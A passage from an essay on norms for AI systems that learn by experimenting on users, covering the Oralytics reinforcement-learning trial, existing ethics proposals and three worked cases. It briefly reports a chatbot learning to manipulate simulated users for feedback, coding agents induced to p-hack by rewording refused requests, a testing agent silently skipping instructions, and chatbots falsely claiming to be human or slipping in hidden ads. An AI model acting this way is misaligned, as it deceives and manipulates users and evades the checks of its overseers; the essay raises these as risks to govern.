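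These pauses would have to be automatic, because a committee can't meet every two hours to look at the next version of a coding model. It could approve the rules, examine a sample of what the system did and decide whether to restart after a pause. An agent this fast therefore needs a more detailed plan than a drug trial does, and Begg's reliance on a committee's judgement would work badly for it.

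### HeartSteps and Oralytics

Some health researchers have already let a learning algorithm choose what people get, with an ethics board's approval and participants' consent. HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests short walks. Its first trial, reported by Predrag Klasnja and colleagues in 2019, used a fixed probability of sending a suggestion. The suggestions raised people's step counts over the next half hour by about a quarter, but the effect faded over the six-week trial. Peng Liao and colleagues then designed a form of Thompson sampling for the app. The algorithm learned when a suggestion was worth sending and kept the probability of sending one away from 0 and 1.

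The Oralytics trial used a similar method to encourage tooth brushing. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the trial enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024. Each patient received an electric toothbrush with sensors and used an app for 70 days. Twice a day, an hour before the patient usually brushed, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), the prompts offered a chance to win a gift for the patient or a charity, gave feedback on earlier brushing, or taught something about oral health.

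The algorithm worked like this:

1. Collect the person's current situation *s*, which includes the time of day, how well they brushed over the past week, how many prompts they got and whether they used the app.
2. Estimate how much better the outcome would be with a prompt than without one. The estimate is a weighted sum, *f*(*s*)ᵀβ, and the algorithm keeps track of how uncertain it is about the weights β.
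3. Turn the estimate into a probability of sending the prompt, π = E[ρ(*f*(*s*)ᵀβ)], where ρ is a smooth S-shaped curve and the average covers all plausible values of β.
4. Send the prompt with probability π.
5. Every Sunday morning, update the weights using everyone's results so far.

Ordinary Thompson sampling would use a sharp step in place of the curve ρ, so π would be the probability that a prompt helps. The smooth curve makes the results easier to replicate. The score rose with good brushing and fell for prompts that were likely to make later ones less effective, which made the algorithm less likely to send too many.

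The researchers also kept π within fixed limits, so everyone always had some chance of getting a prompt and some chance of being left alone. This left enough data to compare the two. With limits of 20% and 80%, for example, a person could expect between 28 and 112 prompts over the 140 decisions.

### When the algorithm failed

Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, explain how they prepared for faults. They tried an early version on ten people, then wrote the backup procedures before the main trial:

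- Every morning, the system made a schedule for the next 70 days. If a phone couldn't fetch a new schedule, it followed the last one it had.
- If the system couldn't make a schedule, it sent each prompt with a probability of 0.5.
- If some data arrived damaged or late, the system stored it but didn't learn from it.

Staff checked daily how many prompts each person had received and called the engineers if the number was too high or too low. The backups kept the app running without anyone having to improvise, which mattered because the researchers had publicly registered the algorithm as part of the treatment. If they had changed it partway through, other scientists wouldn't have known what the trial had tested.

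The trial ran to completion, but despite careful monitoring, an engineering fault spoiled the records of seven of the 79 participants, so Trella and colleagues analysed the other 72. The random draws let the researchers estimate how a prompt affected the next brushing session, but not whether Oralytics as a whole was better than ordinary dental care, because everybody got the toothbrush and the app. They planned a second phase, a randomised trial, for spring 2025.

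### What made this possible, and what it would cost a company

Oralytics was an easy case in several ways. Each decision had only two options, both mild, and the ethics board could examine the kinds of message in advance. Unlike a count of clicks, the toothbrush data measured something very close to what dentists wanted. Patients knew they were in a study. Trella and colleagues say that a trial with riskier options, such as giving a drug, would need to restrict the algorithm's choices based on the participant's current state.

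The plan fixed the learning procedure and the options but left open what the algorithm would learn. A company could do the same with an AI tutor that chooses between a hint and a worked example. This would be much harder with a tutor that writes its own lessons, because even with a fixed learning procedure, the company could predict little of what pupils would see.

The largest drawback would probably be slower development, which could delay improvements as well as mistakes. When Cursor's engineers noticed Composer asking questions to avoid risky edits, they changed its reward. In a registered trial, that would have changed the treatment. Unless the original plan already permitted such repairs, the company would have had to end the test, put users on a safe version and begin again under a new plan.

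Keeping the odds within limits also deprives some people of a prompt that is clearly worth sending. If the upper limit is 80%, one person in five goes without it. Oralytics made about 11,000 decisions in total, and Cursor's Tab handles that many requests in under three seconds. A company with far more data than Oralytics could use limits of 1% and 99%.

Companies would also worry about showing their plans to competitors. Drug sponsors have the same problem, and regulators let them keep the details of an adaptation rule in a confidential document. A company could give a dated copy of its plan to an outside body and publish the plan when the experiment ends. Outsiders could then check whether the company had changed its measures after seeing the results.

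The other expenses are smaller than they look. Software can count prompts and switch to a backup at almost no cost per user. Ethics review and an independent committee cost more, but the Oralytics researchers paid for review and daily monitoring in a trial of 79 people. A large platform could spread the expense over millions.

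## Norms for AI systems that learn by intervening on people

Unlike the Oralytics researchers, companies that experiment on their own users mostly don't answer to an ethics board, so any limits have to come from norms they adopt or from new laws. Researchers have proposed several sets of norms, and one American state has passed a law on product experiments.

### Existing proposals

In 2016, Bird and colleagues applied the Belmont Report's three principles to autonomous experiments. They read respect for persons as protecting users' autonomy, beneficence as minimising users' risk, and justice as distributing that risk fairly. These are good aims, but an engineer couldn't use them to decide whether to launch a particular test. Taken literally, minimising risk would mean running no experiments. Bird and colleagues were mainly raising questions, including how the usual safeguards might be hard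 to apply to such systems.

Polonioli and colleagues proposed a voluntary framework for A/B tests in 2023. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, quotes their complaint that private tests often affect millions of unaware people without any regulation. Under the framework, companies would fill in a card of 15 questions about each test and send riskier tests to a board of employees and outsiders. People in those riskier tests would give consent and receive compensation, perhaps as premium features. If the outsiders took too long, the employees could approve a test by unanimous agreement. Almost any outside reviewers would be too slow for an AI agent that launches five tests a day, so this exception could easily become the normal route.

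Polonioli and colleagues also worry less about a test when both versions pursue the same goal with different settings, because such a test should only slightly increase or reduce any existing harm. That is plausible when an engineer adjusts the settings by hand, but the chatbot described earlier learned to manipulate simulated users while pursuing the same goal, good feedback, throughout.

Sen and colleagues write for researchers who deliberately expose people or communities to something risky. In 2021, for example, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent flawed code to the Linux operating system project, without telling its maintainers, to study how the project reviews contributions. Sen and colleagues want researchers to show that no safer method would work, use the least exposure that can answer their question, tell people afterwards and follow up for long-term harm. They treat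 exposure as a dose that depends on how often, how intensely and for how long someone encounters the harmful material.

Reducing a harmful exposure can take little effort. Sen and colleagues cite an experiment in which answering 18 survey questions about conspiracy theories increased people's belief in such theories by 3%. Most of the effect disappeared when the questions offered an alternative explanation alongside the conspiracy theory. But their framework assumes that an investigator chooses the exposure and that the study ends, and neither is true of a product that keeps learning from its users.

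Minnesota Statutes' *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) is the closest thing to a binding code for product experiments. Since July 2025, it has required platforms to describe publicly every product experiment on 1,000 or more users. They must give the experimental conditions and report how each one affected users' viewing of content that users themselves call high or low quality, content that fits or goes against their stated preferences, and content that breaks the platform's rules.

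Few companies disclose this much voluntarily, but the clause sets no limits on what a platform may try and doesn't require platforms to report effects on sleep, loneliness or spending. It also leaves out shops and code editors. The threshold may be easy to avoid because the clause doesn't make clear what counts as one experiment. An agent that wrote 100 variants and showed each to 999 people would have experimented on almost 100,000 people, in what could be counted as one experiment or 100.

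Meta's rule that its staff should base launch decisions on criteria fixed beforehand stops the company from fooling itself about what works, but a company can be right that a product works even if the product is harmful.

### Eight norms and where they come from

These proposals and the experience of drug trials support eight norms. The table separates what the literature already says from what is inference.

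| Norm | Stated in the literature | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that adaptation benefits users only with evidence that the measured outcome tracks their good | Prentice's condition for surrogates in drug trials | Applying a similar standard to companies' claims |
| Try only arms that some informed, disinterested judges would recommend | London's argument about medical trials | Extending it to products and to arms that an agent writes |
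| Fix the range of arms, the measures and the stopping conditions in advance, and treat anything outside them as a new experiment | Drug regulators' guidance; Daley and colleagues on measures and duration | Fixing a range when nobody can list the arms |
| Match consent to risk | Polonioli and colleagues; federal rules on waivers | Letting someone outside the company judge the risk |
| Cap each person's total exposure, and exclude or protect vulnerable people | Sen and colleagues on the dose within a study and on vulnerability | One cap across all of a company's experiments |
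| Size the test to the horizon | Feit and Berman's formula, as a way to raise profit | Treating an oversized test as unfair to the extra people in it |
| Give someone independent the power to stop the test | Monitoring committees that advise a trial's sponsor | A power to stop, beyond a right to advise |
| Publish what the test showed about harm | Minnesota Statutes on describing experiments; Sen and colleagues on sharing results | Giving harm priority over other results |

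Choosing these eight, and asking companies to follow all of them together, is also an inference.

### The case for each norm

The norm on claims of benefit exists because adaptation helps people only if the score tracks their good. It restricts only what a company may say in defence of a test. A shop can still test for sales, as long as it doesn't count the sales as a benefit to shoppers when someone weighs the risks. A company could object that hardly any product has evidence that its score tracks people's good, and that even the maker of a plainly useful product would have to keep quiet about its benefits. But the maker can still describe those benefits when it isn't defending a test.

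A short test may not capture the full effect of an intervention. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which the recommendation algorithm reacted to the researchers' change, so the usual short-term measures missed part of the effect.

The limit on which arms may be included rests on London's point that a treatment too bad to give outright is too bad to include in a lottery. For trivial changes, such as moving a search bar, it is enough that the judges see no harm. Because judges may be conventional and reject strange ideas that would have turned out well, the norm requires the support of only some of the judges rather than a majority.

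A stricter version would also forbid studies of harmful designs, and those studies are needed. Researchers could run them on informed volunteers under rules like those Sen and colleagues propose, but a company shouldn't run them on people who have only opened an app.

Fixing the range of interventions in advance matters because nobody can review, monitor or consent to an experiment that has no limits. Engineers can still try a promising idea outside the range by starting a new experiment with a new plan. When a fault needs urgent repair, the experiment's plan can let them return to the last approved version without asking anyone.

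The range should also be set in software wherever possible. Daley and colleagues found that Meta's testing agent loads its written instructions selectively. If it fails to load an instruction, it doesn't follow it, and no error message appears. They also cite work in which people got coding agents to p-hack by rewording a request the agents had refused. A rule against false deadlines that exists only in an agent's instructions could fail in either way.

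Whether a test needs consent should depend on its risk, because people are entitled to decide which risks they take for others' benefit but can't properly consider hundreds of requests. The textbook *Bit by Bit* points out that a completely harmless study can still raise concerns about autonomy, so a low-risk test should at least come with a public notice. The weakness of this norm is that a company would like to call every test low-risk. Linnet Taylor also complains, in Issues in Science and Technology, that much current regulation already makes individuals responsible for their own safety with AI. Both problems get smaller if someone independent assesses the risk and a user's consent never excuses the company from the other norms.

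Exposure needs a cap because risks add up for the person who bears them, while reviewers usually look at one experiment at a time. Mollen (2023) describes people who live in homes that double as laboratories and face one experimental technology after another without a break. Users of a large app face a milder version of this. Suppose a company runs 100 tests and shows each new variant to a random 10% of users. The average user gets ten untested variants, and about 7% of users get 15 or more.

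A company could give each variant points according to its risk and stop assigning new variants to a person who reaches a set limit. Simply counting variants would treat ten button labels as worse than one manipulative message. The points would be rough, but even a rough limit would identify the people with the most exposure, whom most companies probably don't look for.

A company that wants to protect vulnerable people may have to pry to identify them. Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111* offers a partial solution for children. From July 2027, it bars large social media platforms from using targeted advertising or features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay on the accounts of people under 16. Once a new user has spent 25 hours on the platform within six months, the platform must estimate the user's age from information it already has. It must treat the user as a child unless it is at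 least 80% confident that the user is 16 or older. After 50 hours, the required confidence rises to 90%.

Counting doubt in favour of protection is useful, but 25 hours is too late for experiments, since a week-long test would often be over by then. A company should leave people out of its riskier tests until it has good reason to think they are adults. Adults may need protection too. Sen and colleagues argue that vulnerability depends on people's circumstances, so someone who is fine in March may be vulnerable in April after a death in the family.

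The norm on size is simpler to justify, because once a test is big enough to guide the decision, each extra person takes a risk and adds almost no useful information. A company could use the horizon formula to justify an oversized test by assuming that its versions hardly differ, since halving the assumed difference doubles the recommended size. Outsiders can check that assumption against the company's past tests. Honest errors about size also do limited harm. At the best size, the expected losses during the test equal those after it. Doubling that size doubles the losses during the test and halves those after it, so the total is only (2 + ½)/2 = 1.25 times the minimum.

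People who gain from a test are bad at judging when to stop it, so someone else should have the power to do so. This goes further than medicine, where the monitoring committee only makes a recommendation. The stricter rule makes sense because a company testing a shopping feed doesn't need anyone's approval, whereas a drug company that ignores its committee still has to persuade a regulator to approve the drug.

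An outsider who loses nothing by stopping tests may stop too many. The company could limit this by having each stop expire after, say, three days unless the outsider shows some evidence of harm. The outsider would need access to the data to look for that evidence.

Finally, companies should publish what they learn about harm so that others don't harm their own users in the same way. Publication could help manipulators, but a company can reduce that risk by reporting how much a type of message increased regretted purchases without printing the message. Publication could also expose a company that discloses harm voluntarily to lawsuits that less honest companies avoid, which is a good reason to make it compulsory for everyone.

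Secrecy is risky for companies too. *Beyond ATE* (2025) reports that in 2000 Amazon randomly varied the prices it charged customers for the same DVDs. When customers found out, they accused Amazon of price discrimination, and it took a long time to regain their trust.

### Three cases of rising risk

Suppose three companies each want to let an AI agent write and test its own variants. A shop wants to change the words on its checkout button, the maker of a companion chatbot wants to find the best level of warmth, and an advertiser wants messages tailored to persuade each person.

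| Norm | Button wording | Companion's warmth | Personal persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of benefit | None | Only after a trial lasting months | None for sales; possible for a goal the user chose |
| Arms | Any label that says what the button does | Levels that some psychologists would recommend | Messages that serve the user's own goal |
| Fixed in advance | Maximum length, banned phrases, limit on cancelled orders | Coldest and warmest levels, measure of loneliness | Goal, permitted personal data, number of messages |
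| Consent | Public notice | Opt-in; people who refuse keep the companion they have | Opt-in that says who benefits |
| Exposure and vulnerable people | Counts slightly towards the cap | One level for at least a month; no children or people in crisis | Weekly limit; no children or people in crisis |
| Size | About 4% of customers | About 1,570 people per level | A few hundred volunteers first |
| Who can stop it | Automatic rule; outsider checks samples | Outside clinician | Outside body that can read the messages |
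| Published | Entry in a monthly list | Full results | Full results, without the wording of harmful messages |

#### The checkout button

Even this case needs limits. A button labelled "Continue" might produce more sales than one labelled "Pay now", but if it charges the shopper's card immediately, some people will buy things by accident. No disinterested judge would recommend that label, so every label in the range should make clear that pressing the button takes payment. The range should also exclude false deadlines and invented shortages.

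*Beyond ATE* notes that a new interface feature can help experienced users while driving away new ones. The shop should therefore track how many orders first-time buyers cancel within an hour, and pause a label when that number rises.

The test doesn't have to be large. If the shop expects a million customers, one in ten of them buys, and two labels typically differ by a little under one percentage point, the exact version of the horizon formula gives a test of about 20,000 people per label.

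#### The companion chatbot

How often people return to an AI companion is an obvious but poor measure of its success, because lonelier people may return more. The company should measure loneliness itself, which takes weeks, so it can't adapt the companion every day. It would do better to keep each person at one level of warmth for at least a month, compare the groups, and only then move people towards the level that did best.

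Psychologists disagree about whether warmth comforts lonely people or isolates them, so several levels of warmth are probably defensible. Some behaviour should stay out of the range at every level. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips describes asking chatbots in November 2026 whether they were human. One on Character.AI answered "Yes, I am", and another, playing Oscar Wilde, called itself "quite human". A chatbot on the companion service Nastia said it was "not quite human". The Wilde answer might be harmless in a play that the user has set up. But an agent rewarded for return visits could easily learn to give the same answer to someone who really wants to know, so the range should include only truthful answers whenever the question seems sincere.

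Stopping the test can also hurt people. Someone who has talked to a very warm companion every night for a month may feel rejected if it suddenly becomes cold. The plan should let the clinician lower the warmth gradually, except when the warmth itself seems dangerous.

#### The personal persuader

Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, mention a trial of adverts for American users of the free version of ChatGPT in early 2026. They examined nine conversational AI services and found that several passed conversation titles, prompts or screenshots to other companies, often with an identifier that could link the data to a particular user. An agent with such data could learn about a person's fears as well as their purchases.

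Users may not notice when an AI is persuading them. In *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) studied personalised adverts that a chatbot worked into its answers without saying so. Many participants said the AI had influenced their decisions.

An agent that tunes sales messages to each person fails most of the norms. Sales don't measure whether the buyer benefits. A judge acting for the buyer would seldom recommend a message on the grounds that it exploits their worries. Monitoring is also difficult, because everyone gets different messages and only a few people may get the harmful ones. Telling the agent to be truthful wouldn't be enough, since the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories did so partly with true claims.

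The same agent could pass if the user chose the goal. Suppose someone keeps forgetting their blood pressure pills and asks an app to nag them. A pharmacist can say which kinds of message are reasonable, the app can measure blood pressure, and the user can set a limit on messages. This would resemble HeartSteps and Oralytics, except that the agent would write its own prompts.

Political messages are different because no disinterested judge can recommend whom to vote for, although a voter could ask for reminders to vote. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines require AI systems to disclose that they are AI and forbid them from posing as particular kinds of people in forums for public debate. Both rules should be part of the range set for any persuasive agent.

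### Where the norms conflict

Excluding vulnerable people from a test protects them during it, but the company then doesn't learn how the product will affect them afterwards. This is a serious problem for the companion chatbot, because severely lonely people are among its most likely users. Including them in the main test wouldn't help much either. With 1,570 people at each level of warmth, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a change in loneliness of 0.1 standard deviations. If one person in twenty is severely lonely, each group contains only about 78 such people, too few to reliably detect a change in their loneliness smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations.

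The company would do better to study severely lonely people separately, with clinicians involved and enough volunteers to get an answer. Until it has that answer, it should withhold the new level of warmth from those it can identify. It will fail to identify some of them, and no version of these norms removes that risk.

A test of the right size for the main outcome may also be too small to reveal rare harms. If a level of warmth leads one person in 2,000 to a crisis, a group of 1,570 has only about a 54% chance of including even one such case. A group ten times bigger would almost certainly include at least one, but it would also expose about 14,000 more people to a version that might be harmful. The company could keep the test small and then launch in stages, watching for crises at each stage. That seems the best compromise, but some people in the staged launch would still be part of an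 experiment and should know it.

The cap on exposure works against fairness in one respect. Most people who take part in 100 tests get close to their fair share of worse versions, but one in sixteen people who take part in only four gets the worse version every time. This matters little if the cap keeps the total loss small. A company shouldn't enrol people in more tests just to even out their luck.

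Detailed publication may conflict with consent, because future participants who read that an earlier version made people lonelier may expect the same and answer the questions accordingly. Researchers should still disclose the risk and separate the effect of expectations from the effect of the product, for instance by giving a control group the same warning.

When the norms can't all be met, the limits on what people may receive and the power to stop a test should take priority over the test's size and the detail of its publication. A test of a manipulative message still exposes people to manipulation, even if it is well sized and carefully published. This order is also an inference, and someone who cares mainly about the total benefit to everyone might put size first.

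### Does review slow improvement?

Norms like these cause delay, and some of the delay will hurt people by keeping good changes from them. Companies also fear the paperwork. Project DISCO's *Minnesota Bills Miss the Mark and Could Leave Users in Dark* argues that Minnesota's proposed social media rules are overbearing on transparency and likely to create confusion that undermines innovation.

The benefit lost to review depends on how long the change will last. If a new feature will be in use for a year, a week's review loses about 2% of its benefit. But Cursor could release 84 versions of Tab in that week, so reviewing each one would make its method unworkable. Under the norms, reviewers should therefore approve a range of changes, with software enforcing the limits, so that most button labels would need no individual review.

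Companies can also screen ideas without exposing anyone, by using records of what earlier users did. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new rule would have performed from data collected under an old one. If the old system gave user *i* the option *a*<sub>i</sub> with probability *p*<sub>i</sub> and got the result *r*<sub>i</sub>, and the new rule would have given that option with probability *q*<sub>i</sub>, then the estimated average result of the new rule is

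(1/*n*) Σ *r*<sub>i</sub> × *q*<sub>i</sub>/*p*<sub>i</sub>.

Suppose a tutor gave hints at random to 20% of pupils, and the company wants to know what would happen if everyone got one. It can estimate this from the existing data by counting each pupil who got a hint five times and the others zero times. *GrowthHacker* (2025) examines whether AI agents can improve this kind of evaluation by rewriting its code. The paper gives reasons for wanting an alternative to live tests: they can harm users and can take several weeks.

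This works well for choosing between old options. It can't evaluate a message that the old system never sent, because *p*<sub>i</sub> is zero and the records contain no results for that message. Agents that invent new messages will still need some live tests, and those tests need review the most.

### Will companies skip the test and launch to everyone?

Meyer's argument that a test may be no worse than the launches it compares is a reason not to limit review to tests. If only tests need review, a company can avoid review by giving the new version to everyone at once. A version that seriously harms 0.3% of users would harm about three people in a first test on 1,000 people, but 300,000 in an immediate launch to 100 million.

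The limits on arms, the power to stop and the duty to publish harm should apply to the change itself, whether or not the company randomises who receives it. For riskier changes, a company should have to start with a small group. Testing would then be the easiest legal way to launch something new, as it should be. The European Union's rules on testing high-risk AI currently come close to doing the opposite, because they require consent only for tests before launch.

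### Will companies learn without calling it an experiment?

Mollen argues that corporate tests exempt from research ethics don't differ in any important way from the research it covers. Applying different rules to them also invites evasion, because universities and companies often work together and can leave the sensitive part to whichever partner has fewer rules. Facebook's study of emotional posts shows how this can happen, since Cornell's board treated the experiment as a matter for Facebook. Mollen proposes making the ethical demands consistent across all kinds of research.

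Consistent rules shouldn't require a university ethics board to review every experiment on a search bar. If the rules are too strict, a company may stop randomising, change the product for everyone and watch what happens. Users would then face the same risks, and the company would learn less because it would have no control group.

The norms should therefore define an experiment by what the system does, and cover every AI system that experiments, whatever the company calls it and whether or not it randomises. Cursor's Tab and Taobao's suggested searches would count, with light duties as long as their risks are low. A risky change that engineers make by hand after watching users would carry the same duties as one made by an AI system.

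A company could still hide its experiments on users. Volunteers exposed Instacart's price tests by comparing the prices they were shown, but people can't compare private chatbot conversations as easily. An independent party would need the right to inspect records of what different users received.
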